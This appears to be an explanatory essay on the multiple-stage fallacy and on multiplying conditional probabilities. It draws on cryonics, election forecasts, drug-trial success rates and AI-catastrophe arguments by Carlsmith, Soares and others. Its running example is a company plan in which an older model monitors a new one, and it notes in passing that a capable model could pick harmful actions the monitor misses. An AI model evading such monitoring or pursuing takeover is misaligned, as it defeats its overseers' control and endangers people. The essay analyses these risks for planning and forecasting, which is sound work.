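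Kaufman's estimate of 1 in 1,500 depended heavily on one confident answer. He gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything that matters, up from 50% in 2011, after reading a neuroscientist's comments. With the old 50%, his odds would have been about 1 in 150. Someone who finds 1 in 1,500 absurd should probably first dispute his view of how well freezing preserves synapses.

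Yudkowsky still called the revised list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He wrote that people assign more total probability to failure when someone divides it into finer categories, and that he could make cryonics look almost certain to work by grouping the failures together and dividing up the routes to success. Kaufman first replied that this was wrong, then withdrew the reply when he realised he had confused lists of failures with lists of successes. Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew that the higher estimate of failure was the less accurate one, since merging categories lowers the estimate as reliably as splitting them raises it. That question is hard to answer for cryonics, which has no outside check on the total like the market price in Trump's case.

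### What the name gets used for

Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. He noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two failures, one of them disputed, and asked for more examples. As an example of the method working, he gave the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete each step towards an outcome such as a purchase, then multiplies the shares. He said that such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly. A funnel is an easy case, however, because the business can count how many people complete each step. Nobody has such counts for Trump-like candidates or attempts to align a superintelligence.

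Forecasters use the method on harder questions too. One commenter reported that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, used it all the time. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes breaking a complicated question into smaller pieces as usual practice among experienced forecasters. Their use of the method doesn't show that it makes them good forecasters. There is little direct evidence on whether it helps, although multiplying stages did better than estimating directly in a small test with GPT-4 by niplav (2024).

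Other commenters complained that having a name for the fallacy lets people dismiss any argument that multiplies several probabilities without finding a mistake in it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokingly defined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the mistaken belief that equations like the chain rule are false. He thought Yudkowsky had identified a real error, which he described as treating optional stages as required, or failing to condition properly and so giving numbers that are too low. But he thought too many people on LessWrong had picked up the name and skipped the explanation.

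Byrnes is right about the mathematics. If an outcome requires every stage and each number is the correct conditional probability, the product is correct however many stages there are. Using an unconditional probability where the chain rule requires a conditional one is an error of reasoning, and so is counting an unnecessary stage. A critic can demonstrate either error by going through the list of stages, and anyone who accepts the correction has to change the total.

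The rest of Yudkowsky's account warns that people may update too little when they imagine success, avoid numbers near 100%, or keep adding stages to a claim they dislike. These habits are good reasons to expect that a long list has produced too low a number, and to distrust the total more as the list grows. But they do not identify a wrong number in any particular list, and Kelly's answers show that a person can get through 24 items without the product becoming tiny. Yudkowsky's objection to Silver is persuasive because it did identify a wrong number. He pointed to the last two stages and could compare Silver's 25% with a market price.

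Someone who disputes the 33% estimate for the company's plan likewise has to find a probability to change, such as the 80% for staff acting on warnings. The planner should ask why they gave all five conditions 80%. If they chose it only because it felt safe, the 33% is little help in judging the plan.

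## Deciding which conditions the plan really needs

Anyone who thinks the company's 33% is wrong can dispute one of the probabilities or argue that a condition does not belong on the list. It is best to settle the list first, because including a condition the plan doesn't need makes the result too low, however carefully its probability was estimated.

A planner can check the list in four steps:

1. State the outcome the plan has to reach, and by what date.
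2. For each condition, describe a world in which it fails, and ask whether the plan could still reach the outcome there.
3. Merge conditions that restate each other.
4. Where any one of several conditions would be enough, replace them with a single condition: at least one of them holds.

For example, if an automatic brake could stop the new model when staff ignore a warning, the company's fourth condition should read "staff act on the warning or the brake works". If each has an 80% chance and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The plan's score then rises from 33% to 39%.

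Suppose a cautious manager adds a sixth condition, that the older model raises the alarm whenever the new one tries something harmful. The first three conditions already imply this, so multiplying by another 80% would lower the original score to 26% without identifying any new way for the plan to fail.

The most likely alternative route to a good outcome may not involve the review at all. If the new model never attempts anything harmful, nothing goes wrong even if all five conditions fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and the review has a 33% chance of working when the company needs it. The probability of no serious harm is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 66%. The company should use that figure when deciding whether to release the model, and the 16 percentage points that the review adds when deciding whether the review is worth the cost.

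### What counts as success

The choice of outcome can also bias the estimate. The forecaster Eli Lifland made this complaint in his review of a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that make them fairly confident of winning. With AI, the final position would be one where well-behaved systems are in use and there is almost no chance that anyone will create a dangerous one. An earlier stable position might be one where the leading developers have agreed to slow down and weaker, trustworthy AI systems watch for dangerous ones.

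Lifland thought that asking about a catastrophe leads readers to picture one or a few AI systems and judge whether they would take over. A lasting safe state requires that nobody who can deploy such a system does so. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%.

The company's plan looks different by this standard, since none of its five conditions covers competitors or next year's model. Time also matters, because an arrangement with a 98% chance of holding each year, given that it has held so far, has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years.

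Carlsmith replied that aiming for a very good future would cover too much, including people misusing well-behaved AI, mediocre outcomes without catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still argued that even someone concerned only with catastrophe needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent one.

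A planner can reasonably choose a narrow or a broad outcome, but should not list the conditions for a narrow one and then report the score as the chance of a broad one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future, and point out that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. Humanity could lose its influence gradually, as people delegate more and more decisions. A review of individual actions might stop a sudden attack but still approve each step of that gradual loss.

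### Soares's three conditions for survival

Carlsmith's report also drew criticism from Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes replies from Carlsmith. Soares objected that the report treated catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that every item on a list has to be true, and survival as disjunctive, meaning that one item is enough. He wanted to see a conjunctive argument for survival as well, and gave an example. For humanity to make it to 2070 alive, it needs all three of these:

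- at least 20 years to prepare;
- a technical problem of alignment that turns out to be fairly easy;
- a research culture that deals with alignment competently.

He wrote that somebody trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He said the numbers were not his own and were only meant to show what such an argument feels like.

Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, which clearly deserves a probability below 100%. Humanity has some chance even with less than 20 years, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He was also unsure what "the probability that you need all three" would mean. If it means the probability that survival is hopeless without them, it is odd to estimate that probability while also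 believing that survival without them has a fair chance.

The law of total probability gets around this difficulty. It divides the future into two cases, one where all the conditions hold and one where at least one fails, and weights the chance of success in each case by how likely the case is:

P(success) = P(all hold) × P(success|all hold) + P(not all hold) × P(success|not all hold)

Nobody has to decide whether the conditions are strictly necessary. They have to estimate how often things would turn out well without the full set. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of survival if all three conditions hold, and a 15% chance otherwise. Then:

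0.225 × 0.95 + 0.775 × 0.15 = 0.33

The estimate rises from 22.5% to 33%, and over a third of the new figure comes from worlds where at least one condition fails. The 95% is also important because a list can leave out something the plan needs. Even if Soares's three conditions all held, humanity could still make some unrelated blunder.

The 15% now deserves more attention than any number Soares supplied, because raising it to 25% would add almost 8 percentage points to the answer, while raising any of the three original probabilities by 10 points would add between 2 and 4.

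It also covers very different worlds. If the three conditions are independent, there is a 45% chance that exactly one fails (a near miss) and a 32.5% chance that two or more do. A 25% chance of survival in the near misses and a 1% chance in the rest would give roughly a 15% chance across all the cases where at least one condition fails. This division is useful because Carlsmith's objections concern the near misses. The most likely near miss, in which only the 20 years are missing, is as likely as all three conditions holding.

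Even with the repair, it isn't safe to keep lengthening the list. Suppose a fourth condition is added, with a 50% chance given the other three. The chance that they all hold drops to 11.25%. The cases where at least one condition fails now include some in which Soares's original three hold, so the 15% chance of survival when any condition fails has to rise. If survival has a 97% chance when all four hold, it needs about a 25% chance otherwise for the total to stay at 33%. Leaving it at 15% gives a total of 24%, which lowers the estimate only because the list is longer.

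### A longer list

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, a 2022 post by Soares (So8res), gives a much longer list of roughly fifteen main things that need to go right. They are grouped under the state of the world, the technical problem, and the inner workings of the organisations that build AGI. Soares called the list a toy model and did not multiply anything, but it suits the four steps well.

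Some items overlap. For example, the team building AGI must not split up in a way that spreads the technology to other organisations, and it must not leak the technology. A planner could merge these into the single condition that the technology stays with the team.

Other conditions already include alternatives. Very likely, either a leading organisation must be the only one able to build AGI for several years, or every organisation that can build it must be cautious and friendly. On the technical side, researchers must be able to divide up the work, or the work must not need many sequential steps, or they must have a lot of time. Any one alternative is enough to meet its condition, so multiplying their probabilities together would wrongly treat them all as necessary.

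Soares acknowledged that some of the items can also make up for one another. Good enough technical solutions might remove the need for a well-run team or for global coordination. He added that people might bypass the entire list by learning to emulate a human brain on a computer before anyone builds AGI. He wrote that the chance of avoiding the alignment problem in some such way sets a minimum for the chance of survival, though he still put the chance of ruin above 90%.

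A commenter called titotal found another route, in which alignment fails and an early AI turns against humanity but loses. Titotal complained that Soares treated the AI's victory as nearly certain without even stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He noted that people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second, and that AlphaGo Zero outdid 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself.

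Bensinger gives the right kind of answer by arguing that humanity would have little chance in the world titotal described. But even a small chance should be counted, as it was with cryonics, because the probability of meeting every condition can also be small. Fifteen independent conditions at 80% each multiply to only 3.5%.

### Long lists of failures and of routes

Soares's title calls ruin disjunctive, which means that survival is conjunctive. If survival needs fifteen things to go right, any one of fifteen failures is enough for ruin. A critic can therefore commit the multiple-stage fallacy by listing ways the plan could fail instead of conditions it needs to succeed.

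Suppose the critic thinks of ten possible failures and gives each a 10% chance. Avoiding all of them is a conjunction of ten conditions, each with a 90% chance. If the conditions are independent, the plan has a 65% chance of failing. With twenty such conditions, that rises to 88%. Jeff Kaufman's list of ways cryonics could fail had this form.

Arguments of this sort about AI often come without numbers. Kaj Sotala wrote a chapter on the many ways AI development could go wrong, any one of which could lead to disaster. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a narrower claim, that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. The claim has "a disjunctive character", according to the article, because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

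Both may well be right that one route would be enough, but the number of routes doesn't determine how probable the outcome is. Ten routes with a 1% chance each give a total of at most 10%. Readers who hear only that there are many routes may assume the total is high without checking whether any of them is likely.

Overlap between routes can inflate the total too. Simply adding ten failures at 10% each gives 100%, as though no two could happen together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a formula that avoids this. After an AI takeover, with probability p₁p₂, there are two ways for doom to follow:

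p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) means the second way counts only when the first has not already led to doom. If p₃ and p₄ are both 50%, doom follows 75% of takeovers.

When any one of the listed items would be enough for a plan to succeed, the bias makes success look too likely. Carlsmith included a positively worded version of his argument in an appendix, in which humanity survives if any one of his premises is false. Soares was not reassured by seeing a 5% chance of catastrophe become a 95% chance of survival. He wrote that someone who gives about 50% to each of n items, any one of which is enough, ends up near (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ. That is 7/8 for three items and 63/64 for six. Carlsmith explained that he meant the positive version to correct for a different bias, in which readers think scepticism is virtuous and so give a low probability to whatever claim is in front of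 them.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives a disjunctive argument for survival, with four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built anyway, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four routes to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each route has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability of doom is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

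A person who assigns 50% to every item would therefore put humanity's chance of survival at 12.5% using Soares's list and almost 94% using this one, entirely because the two lists are structured differently.

The two lists can also be combined. Soares's conditions look like requirements for one of the four routes, the one where powerful systems have acceptable goals. Suppose this route has his illustrative 22.5% chance, and each of the other three has a 10% chance if the routes before it fail. The probability of doom is then 0.775 × 0.9³, or 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of survival. Most real plans probably need a mixed structure like this, with several routes to the outcome and a list of conditions for each.

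### Whether an argument has a true shape

Carlsmith thought that an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that a good breakdown brings out that amount and no more. He did not think the answer was to shorten lists or to prefer disjunctive ones. He gives the example of the claim that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, where it is right to separate the parts and multiply their probabilities. Where some underlying fact connects the steps, he would make that fact a premise. If Trump's chance of the nomination depended mostly on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked about that directly, and then allowed for the chance that he would win without being one.

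The lightning case is easy because the lottery, the lightning and the shark are all part of the claim, so nobody has to investigate whether all three are necessary. "Humanity is alive in 2070" does not include 20 years of preparation, so whether survival requires them is a question about the world, and people who accept Carlsmith's principle can still disagree about it. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but said that survival is more properly conjunctive and that Carlsmith had broken it down the wrong way.

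Carlsmith had reasons for his breakdown. He thought nearly every story of catastrophe involves the things his premises describe, and he doubted that worlds where one of those premises is false account for more than half of the risk. He also thought reasonable people could be uncertain about the arrival of AI and the difficulty of alignment for largely separate reasons, which is a good argument for treating them as separate premises.

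But to judge whether a premise is necessary, he had to estimate how likely catastrophe is when it is false. That is the same kind of estimate as the 15% in the repaired version of Soares's argument. So nobody can find out how conjunctive an argument is without already knowing part of the answer. That part at least answers a more specific question than the original. Two people who disagree about humanity's overall chances might still agree about what would happen if alignment were easy and the research culture were poor.

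There is probably also no single correct breakdown. Replying to critics, Cappelen and colleagues describe their four routes as a useful way of dividing up possible futures and say they do not regard it as "uniquely correct". The mathematics supports this view, since any breakdown gives the right total if it covers all the cases and the conditional probabilities are right. What Carlsmith calls taste may be better understood as skill in choosing a breakdown whose probabilities people can estimate well.

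One check doesn't require knowing the right breakdown. Soares recommended making a conjunctive case for catastrophe and another for survival, then reconciling the two. The philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed something similar. Adding up the ways AI could cause a catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, because the list will miss some. Listing the ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk for the same reason. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

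The illustrative figures fail this check. If survival to 2070 needs all three of Soares's conditions, and they have a 22.5% chance of holding together, the risk is at least 77.5%. With 50% for each of the four survival routes, the risk is at most 6.25%. The different time frames don't resolve the conflict. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, but humanity cannot survive that long without surviving to 2070. Anyone who finds both sets of numbers reasonable has to reject an assumption, and an obvious candidate is the claim that all three conditions are necessary, because a ban or a scientific barrier could save humanity even if alignment were hard.

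Dung's example of a missing route is a world with many superhuman AI systems that do not share human goals, where none can take control because the others would stop it. He argued that adding an item for "all other routes" does not solve the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Cappelen and colleagues were willing to add Dung's example as a fifth route. If it also has a 50% chance of working when the other four fail, the risk halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

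They also accepted that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound is far too high. They compared the method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is generous, because people know from long experience why friends skip parties, but have no experience yet of humanity surviving an extremely powerful AI.

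## Putting a probability on each condition

After listing the conditions a plan needs, a planner has to estimate the probability of each one. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a condition about future AI is 85% or 90% likely, and over a long list the difference is large. If there are ten conditions and each is 85% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all ten hold is about 20%. At 90% each it is about 35%, and at 95% it is about 60%.

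| Number of conditions | 85% each | 90% each | 95% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The error in the product depends mostly on whether the errors in the individual probabilities go in the same direction. Suppose the correct probability is 90% for each of ten conditions. A planner who writes 85% for all ten gets 20% instead of 35%. Another planner, who writes 85% for five conditions and 95% for the other five, is also off by five points on each but gets 34%. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, but unrelated errors partly do, so with ten unrelated errors the typical error in the product (measured as a ratio) is only about three times the error in one condition.

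A long product of probabilities need not come out too low, because an overestimate at one stage can make up for an underestimate at another. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of avoiding an underestimate at each of six stages. The chance of avoiding one at all six is only 26%, but this doesn't show that the total is probably too low, since the total can be accurate even if some stages are underestimated.

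Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions is therefore unreliable mainly when people tend to err in one direction. Psychologists have looked for such tendencies since the 1970s, and their findings depend on whether people are judging the probability of the whole list or of each condition.

### Judging the whole from its parts

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes three of them. The first paid out if the player drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. The second paid out if the player drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of winning was 0.9^7, or 48%, yet a significant majority preferred it to the first. The third paid out if the player drew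 red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning was 52%, yet most people preferred the first.

Tversky and Kahneman explained both mistakes by anchoring, the habit of starting from a readily available number and adjusting it too little. Someone who starts from 90% and adjusts downwards for seven draws stops too early, and so does someone who starts from 10% and adjusts upwards. In another of their demonstrations, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

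Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A project such as developing a new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who anchor on the probability of a single event will therefore overestimate the project's chance of success. They also expected people to underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor or a human body will fail. Either can fail if any one essential part fails, but people anchor on the small chance that a single part will.

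The bets are better evidence of the direction of this bias than of its size. Somebody who prefers a 48% chance to a 50% chance may have overestimated the 48% chance by only a few points. Bar-Hillel's players also knew the probability of each draw, but nobody knows the probability of each condition in an alignment plan. Multiplying corrects the players' mistake, since 0.9^7 is 48% whatever number a person's estimate starts from, but it doesn't test whether the 90% was right.

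### Listing the steps of a task

The planning fallacy, which Kaufman hoped to avoid by thinking through the steps, is another reason to expect people to overrate plans. *Backward planning*, a paper on how people predict completion times, reports that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Researchers have found such underestimates in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The fallacy concerns time, not probability, but a planner who underestimates how long everything will take has probably also underrated the chance that something goes wrong.

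One explanation is that people do not think of all the steps. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* cites a 2004 study by Kruger and Evans in which people who broke a task into its steps gave longer estimates and showed less of the planning fallacy. This supports listing a plan's conditions, but the study did not test multiplying their probabilities. The benefit came from thinking about the parts before estimating the total, which a planner can do without putting a number on any of them.

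Later results are less encouraging. In a randomized survey experiment with online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Huang (2021) found that having people break down a to-do list did not measurably reduce the planning fallacy. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that breaking down tasks raises time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty about chance events, such as whether a train will be late. If that holds up, listing conditions may do less to correct optimism about alignment, where much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance of how future systems will work. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

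### How splitting changes the answer

The way somebody divides up an event can change its judged probability even when the event stays the same. "Death from an accident" and "death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same deaths, but the longer description tends to seem more probable. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory around this effect. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, according to how much support each description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is:

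s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Dividing A into parts increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make the possibilities more vivid. Suppose a manager finds success and failure equally well supported, and so gives the company's review a 50% chance of success. A colleague then lists five ways it could fail, which doubles the support for failure. The judged chance of success falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, although the manager could already have inferred everything on the list.

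The experiments support Yudkowsky's complaint that a detailed list of failures, like Kaufman's for cryonics, makes failure seem more likely, but they do not show that the resulting estimate is less accurate. Such a list can remind people of dangers they would have overlooked, while also making them overestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman had pointed out in 1974 that an expedition can seem exceedingly dangerous when someone vividly portrays the difficulties it might meet, but that people can also grossly underestimate a risk because the dangers don't come to mind.

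The theory also has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them. A planner who gives an 80% chance that staff will act on warnings may not give a 20% chance that they won't, so it is worth asking for both probabilities.

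Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied a related bias called partition dependence. They argued that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore lean towards a third when three possibilities are listed and towards a quarter when there are four. Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it too.

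*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's earlier study of the effect. The replication mostly succeeded, although the effects were weaker and two of the original results did not consistently reappear. Prediction markets may show the bias too. The Journalist's Resource summarises a 2013 study of partition dependence in these markets, titled *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*. A market price like the one Yudkowsky used against Silver is a useful outside check, but the price may depend partly on how the market divided up the outcomes.

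*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the judgment as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. With invented weights, the model shows what the bias could do to a product score. Suppose people put 80% of the weight on what they know and 20% on equal shares, and that what they know justifies 95% for a condition. If the only possibilities on the page are that the condition holds or fails, the equal share is 50%, and they will answer:

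0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Ten such answers multiply to 22%, but the correct product is 60%. If the form lists three separate ways for each condition to fail, each condition has four possibilities, so the equal share drops to 25%, each answer becomes 81%, and the product falls to 12%.

But the same pull towards the middle raises the estimate when a condition is unlikely. Someone whose knowledge justifies 5% would answer 14%, so three such conditions would have a joint chance of 1 in 364 instead of 1 in 8,000. This makes a plan with many fairly safe conditions look worse than it is, and a plan that depends on a few very unlikely ones look far better than it is.

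Fox and Clemen's results concern lists of possibilities where exactly one comes true. A plan's conditions can all hold together, so the model applies to each condition separately. Extending it to the product of many conditions' probabilities is an inference.

### The pull towards even odds

An older experiment comes closer to what a planner does with each condition. Tversky and Kahneman chose 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group of people named a value they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of being higher than the truth. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was too high. If neither group was biased, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1, closer to even odds.

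This partly supports Yudkowsky's view. Judging whether a stated condition will hold resembles the second group's task, and that group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. But the first group erred in the other direction. Events it considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time.

Errors of this size would make a large difference when judging a plan with five conditions. Someone who erred like the second group would give 66% to conditions that hold 74% of the time, and would get a product of 13% instead of 22%. Someone who erred like the first group would give 90% when 76% is right, and would get 59% instead of 25%. How a question is asked can therefore determine whether the product is too low or too high.

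In another of their experiments, an irrelevant description moved people's answers to 50%. People estimated the probability that a man called Dick was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some knew that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the numbers were reversed. Without a description, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. When they also read that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked, both groups answered 50%. A planner who has a measured rate for a condition could make the same mistake and answer 50% after reading a paragraph of general discussion about it. If this happened with five conditions at 70% each, their product would fall from 17% to 3%.

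Experiments with urns give some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that people change their minds too little when they imagine that earlier stages succeeded. Suppose two-thirds of an urn's balls are one colour and a third are another, and that red and white are at first equally likely to be the more common. If someone then draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones, the odds are 16 to 1 that red is more common. Tversky and Kahneman report that people's answers to such problems are far less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency called conservatism. Those people had seen the evidence, and an imagined success may well move them even less. However, Dick's description had too much influence, so people do not always underreact.

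### Whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate

Biases in the parts would matter less if splitting a question into parts usually improved the estimate. Research on this goes back at least to Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), who gave some people a whole question and others the same question in parts. People given the parts answered better, especially on subjects they knew little about. But these questions were about quantities, where a person might multiply the number of households by how much each one buys. Errors in such an estimate can go either way. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so multiplying by each further condition can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

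Niplav's small test with GPT-4, in which multiplying stages did better than estimating directly, is closer to the disputed method, but a single test of one model isn't enough to show how people behave. There seems to be no published experiment in which people estimate a long chain of conditional probabilities for real events, multiply them, and compare the products with how often the events happened. Such an experiment would have to be large, because among 200 events with a product of 2%, about four should happen if the products are right and about 12 if the true chance is 6%. Silver's forecast and Kaufman's estimate are two cases, and only one has an outcome.

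The two main findings of this literature, that people apparently overrate plans and that they supposedly underrate them when they multiply, are compatible because they concern different tasks. Someone who judges a plan as a whole is likely to anchor on how probable each step seems, or on how coherent the story is, and so give too high a number. If the same person fills in a form with ten conditions, they may write 80% or 85% where 95% is right and get a product that is too low. With no new information, a manager could therefore go from believing that the review will probably work to calculating that it almost certainly won't.

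The evidence for the first bias is stronger, because Bar-Hillel's bets have known probabilities and the planning fallacy appears in tasks that people went on to complete. The second bias is inferred from several separate findings (the pull towards equal shares, cautious odds and small updates), on the assumption that their effects add up over a long list. That is plausible when each condition is fairly likely to hold. But people who are overconfident about each condition will get a product that is too high, and Tversky and Kahneman's first group was very overconfident.

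### Drug trials, where the stages have measured rates

Drug companies have plenty of data for forecasting whether a drug will get through every stage of development. A new drug normally goes through Phase 1 trials, which test safety, Phase 2, which test whether it works for a particular disease, and Phase 3, which test it on more people and against existing treatments. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes at 1,103 companies between 2006 and 2015. About 63.2% of programmes got from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 30.7% of those in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3, and 49.6% of those in Phase 3 led to approval. The analysis multiplied these rates to get a 9.6% chance of going from Phase 1 to approval.

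Analysts estimate a drug's chances in Phase 2 from the record of drugs that reached Phase 2, all of which had passed Phase 1. Each rate is therefore conditional on the earlier successes without anyone having to imagine them, which removes the error that Yudkowsky worried about most.

Even so, multiplication can give the wrong answer if the records have gaps. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) analysed 406,038 entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Multiplying the success rates for each phase gave an overall rate of 6.9%, while tracking each programme from start to finish and counting how many reached approval gave 13.8%.

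For example, suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 50 go on to Phase 2, 25 go on to Phase 3 and regulators approve 10. The true success rate is 10%. Suppose also that the Phase 2 records are missing for 5 of the 25 drugs that reached Phase 3. An analyst who counts only recorded steps will see 45 of 100 drugs enter Phase 2, 20 of those 45 enter Phase 3, and 10 of the 25 in Phase 3 win approval. Multiplying these rates gives 8%, because the five drugs with missing records look as if they failed after Phase 1.

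Wong and colleagues filled such gaps by assuming that a drug with records for Phases 1 and 3 had also passed Phase 2. They note that the two methods should agree if no steps are missing. The difference between 6.9% and 13.8% therefore shows that poor inputs can halve the answer even in a field with excellent data, but it is not evidence that multiplying is unsound. Some drugs skip Phase 2 because their early results are compelling, and Wong and colleagues count these as having passed it. Skipping a phase is like an alternative route in an alignment plan, and a product of probabilities that treats Phase 2 as compulsory will miss it.

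Counting whole paths also has a weakness, which probably lowers the 13.8% somewhat. The calculation includes programmes that failed early but leaves out all those still in progress, even those that have reached Phase 3 and so have better prospects than a programme that is just starting.

Measured rates also depend on which cases someone counts. Wong and colleagues put the success rate at 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. For drugs that treat rare diseases, they found 6.2% where the earlier industry analysis had 25.3%, partly because that analysis had left cancers out of the category. Without cancers, their own figure was 13.6%. Rates also change over time. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a drug entering Phase 1 had a 6.7% chance of approval in 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Published rates can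 also contain ordinary mistakes. Wong, Siah and Lo's *Corrigendum* (2018) attributes incorrect figures for some individual phases to a formatting problem in Excel.

A rate can also fail to carry over from one programme to another. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains that decisions in the early phases select which drugs go further, which changes the odds in later phases. A company that lets weak drugs through Phase 1 should not expect the usual success rate in Phase 2. An AI developer has the same problem if it borrows another company's figure for how often reviewers catch harmful actions but has a different model or different earlier safety checks.

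### Choosing the numbers

No alignment plan has a record like this, but rates can be measured for some of its conditions. The company could show its older model several hundred undisguised harmful actions and count how many it recognises. It could also run drills to see how often staff act on warnings. A measured rate is a better starting point than anyone's impression, and Dick's example is a reason to write it down before reading a general discussion of the subject.

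The company then has to check that the rate measures the condition it needs. If staff have a 98% chance of acting on each warning, independently of the others, and the plan requires them to act on all 20 warnings that matter, the condition has a 67% chance of holding. The test cases may also be easier than the ones that matter, since a capable model could choose harmful actions that are hard to catch.

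Planners should be willing to write 98% or 99% where the evidence supports it. Ten conditions at 98% multiply to 82%, but ten at 95% multiply to 60%, so a planner who writes 95% just to seem modest makes the total much more pessimistic. It may help to compare failure rates, because the small-looking step from 95% to 99% cuts the failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

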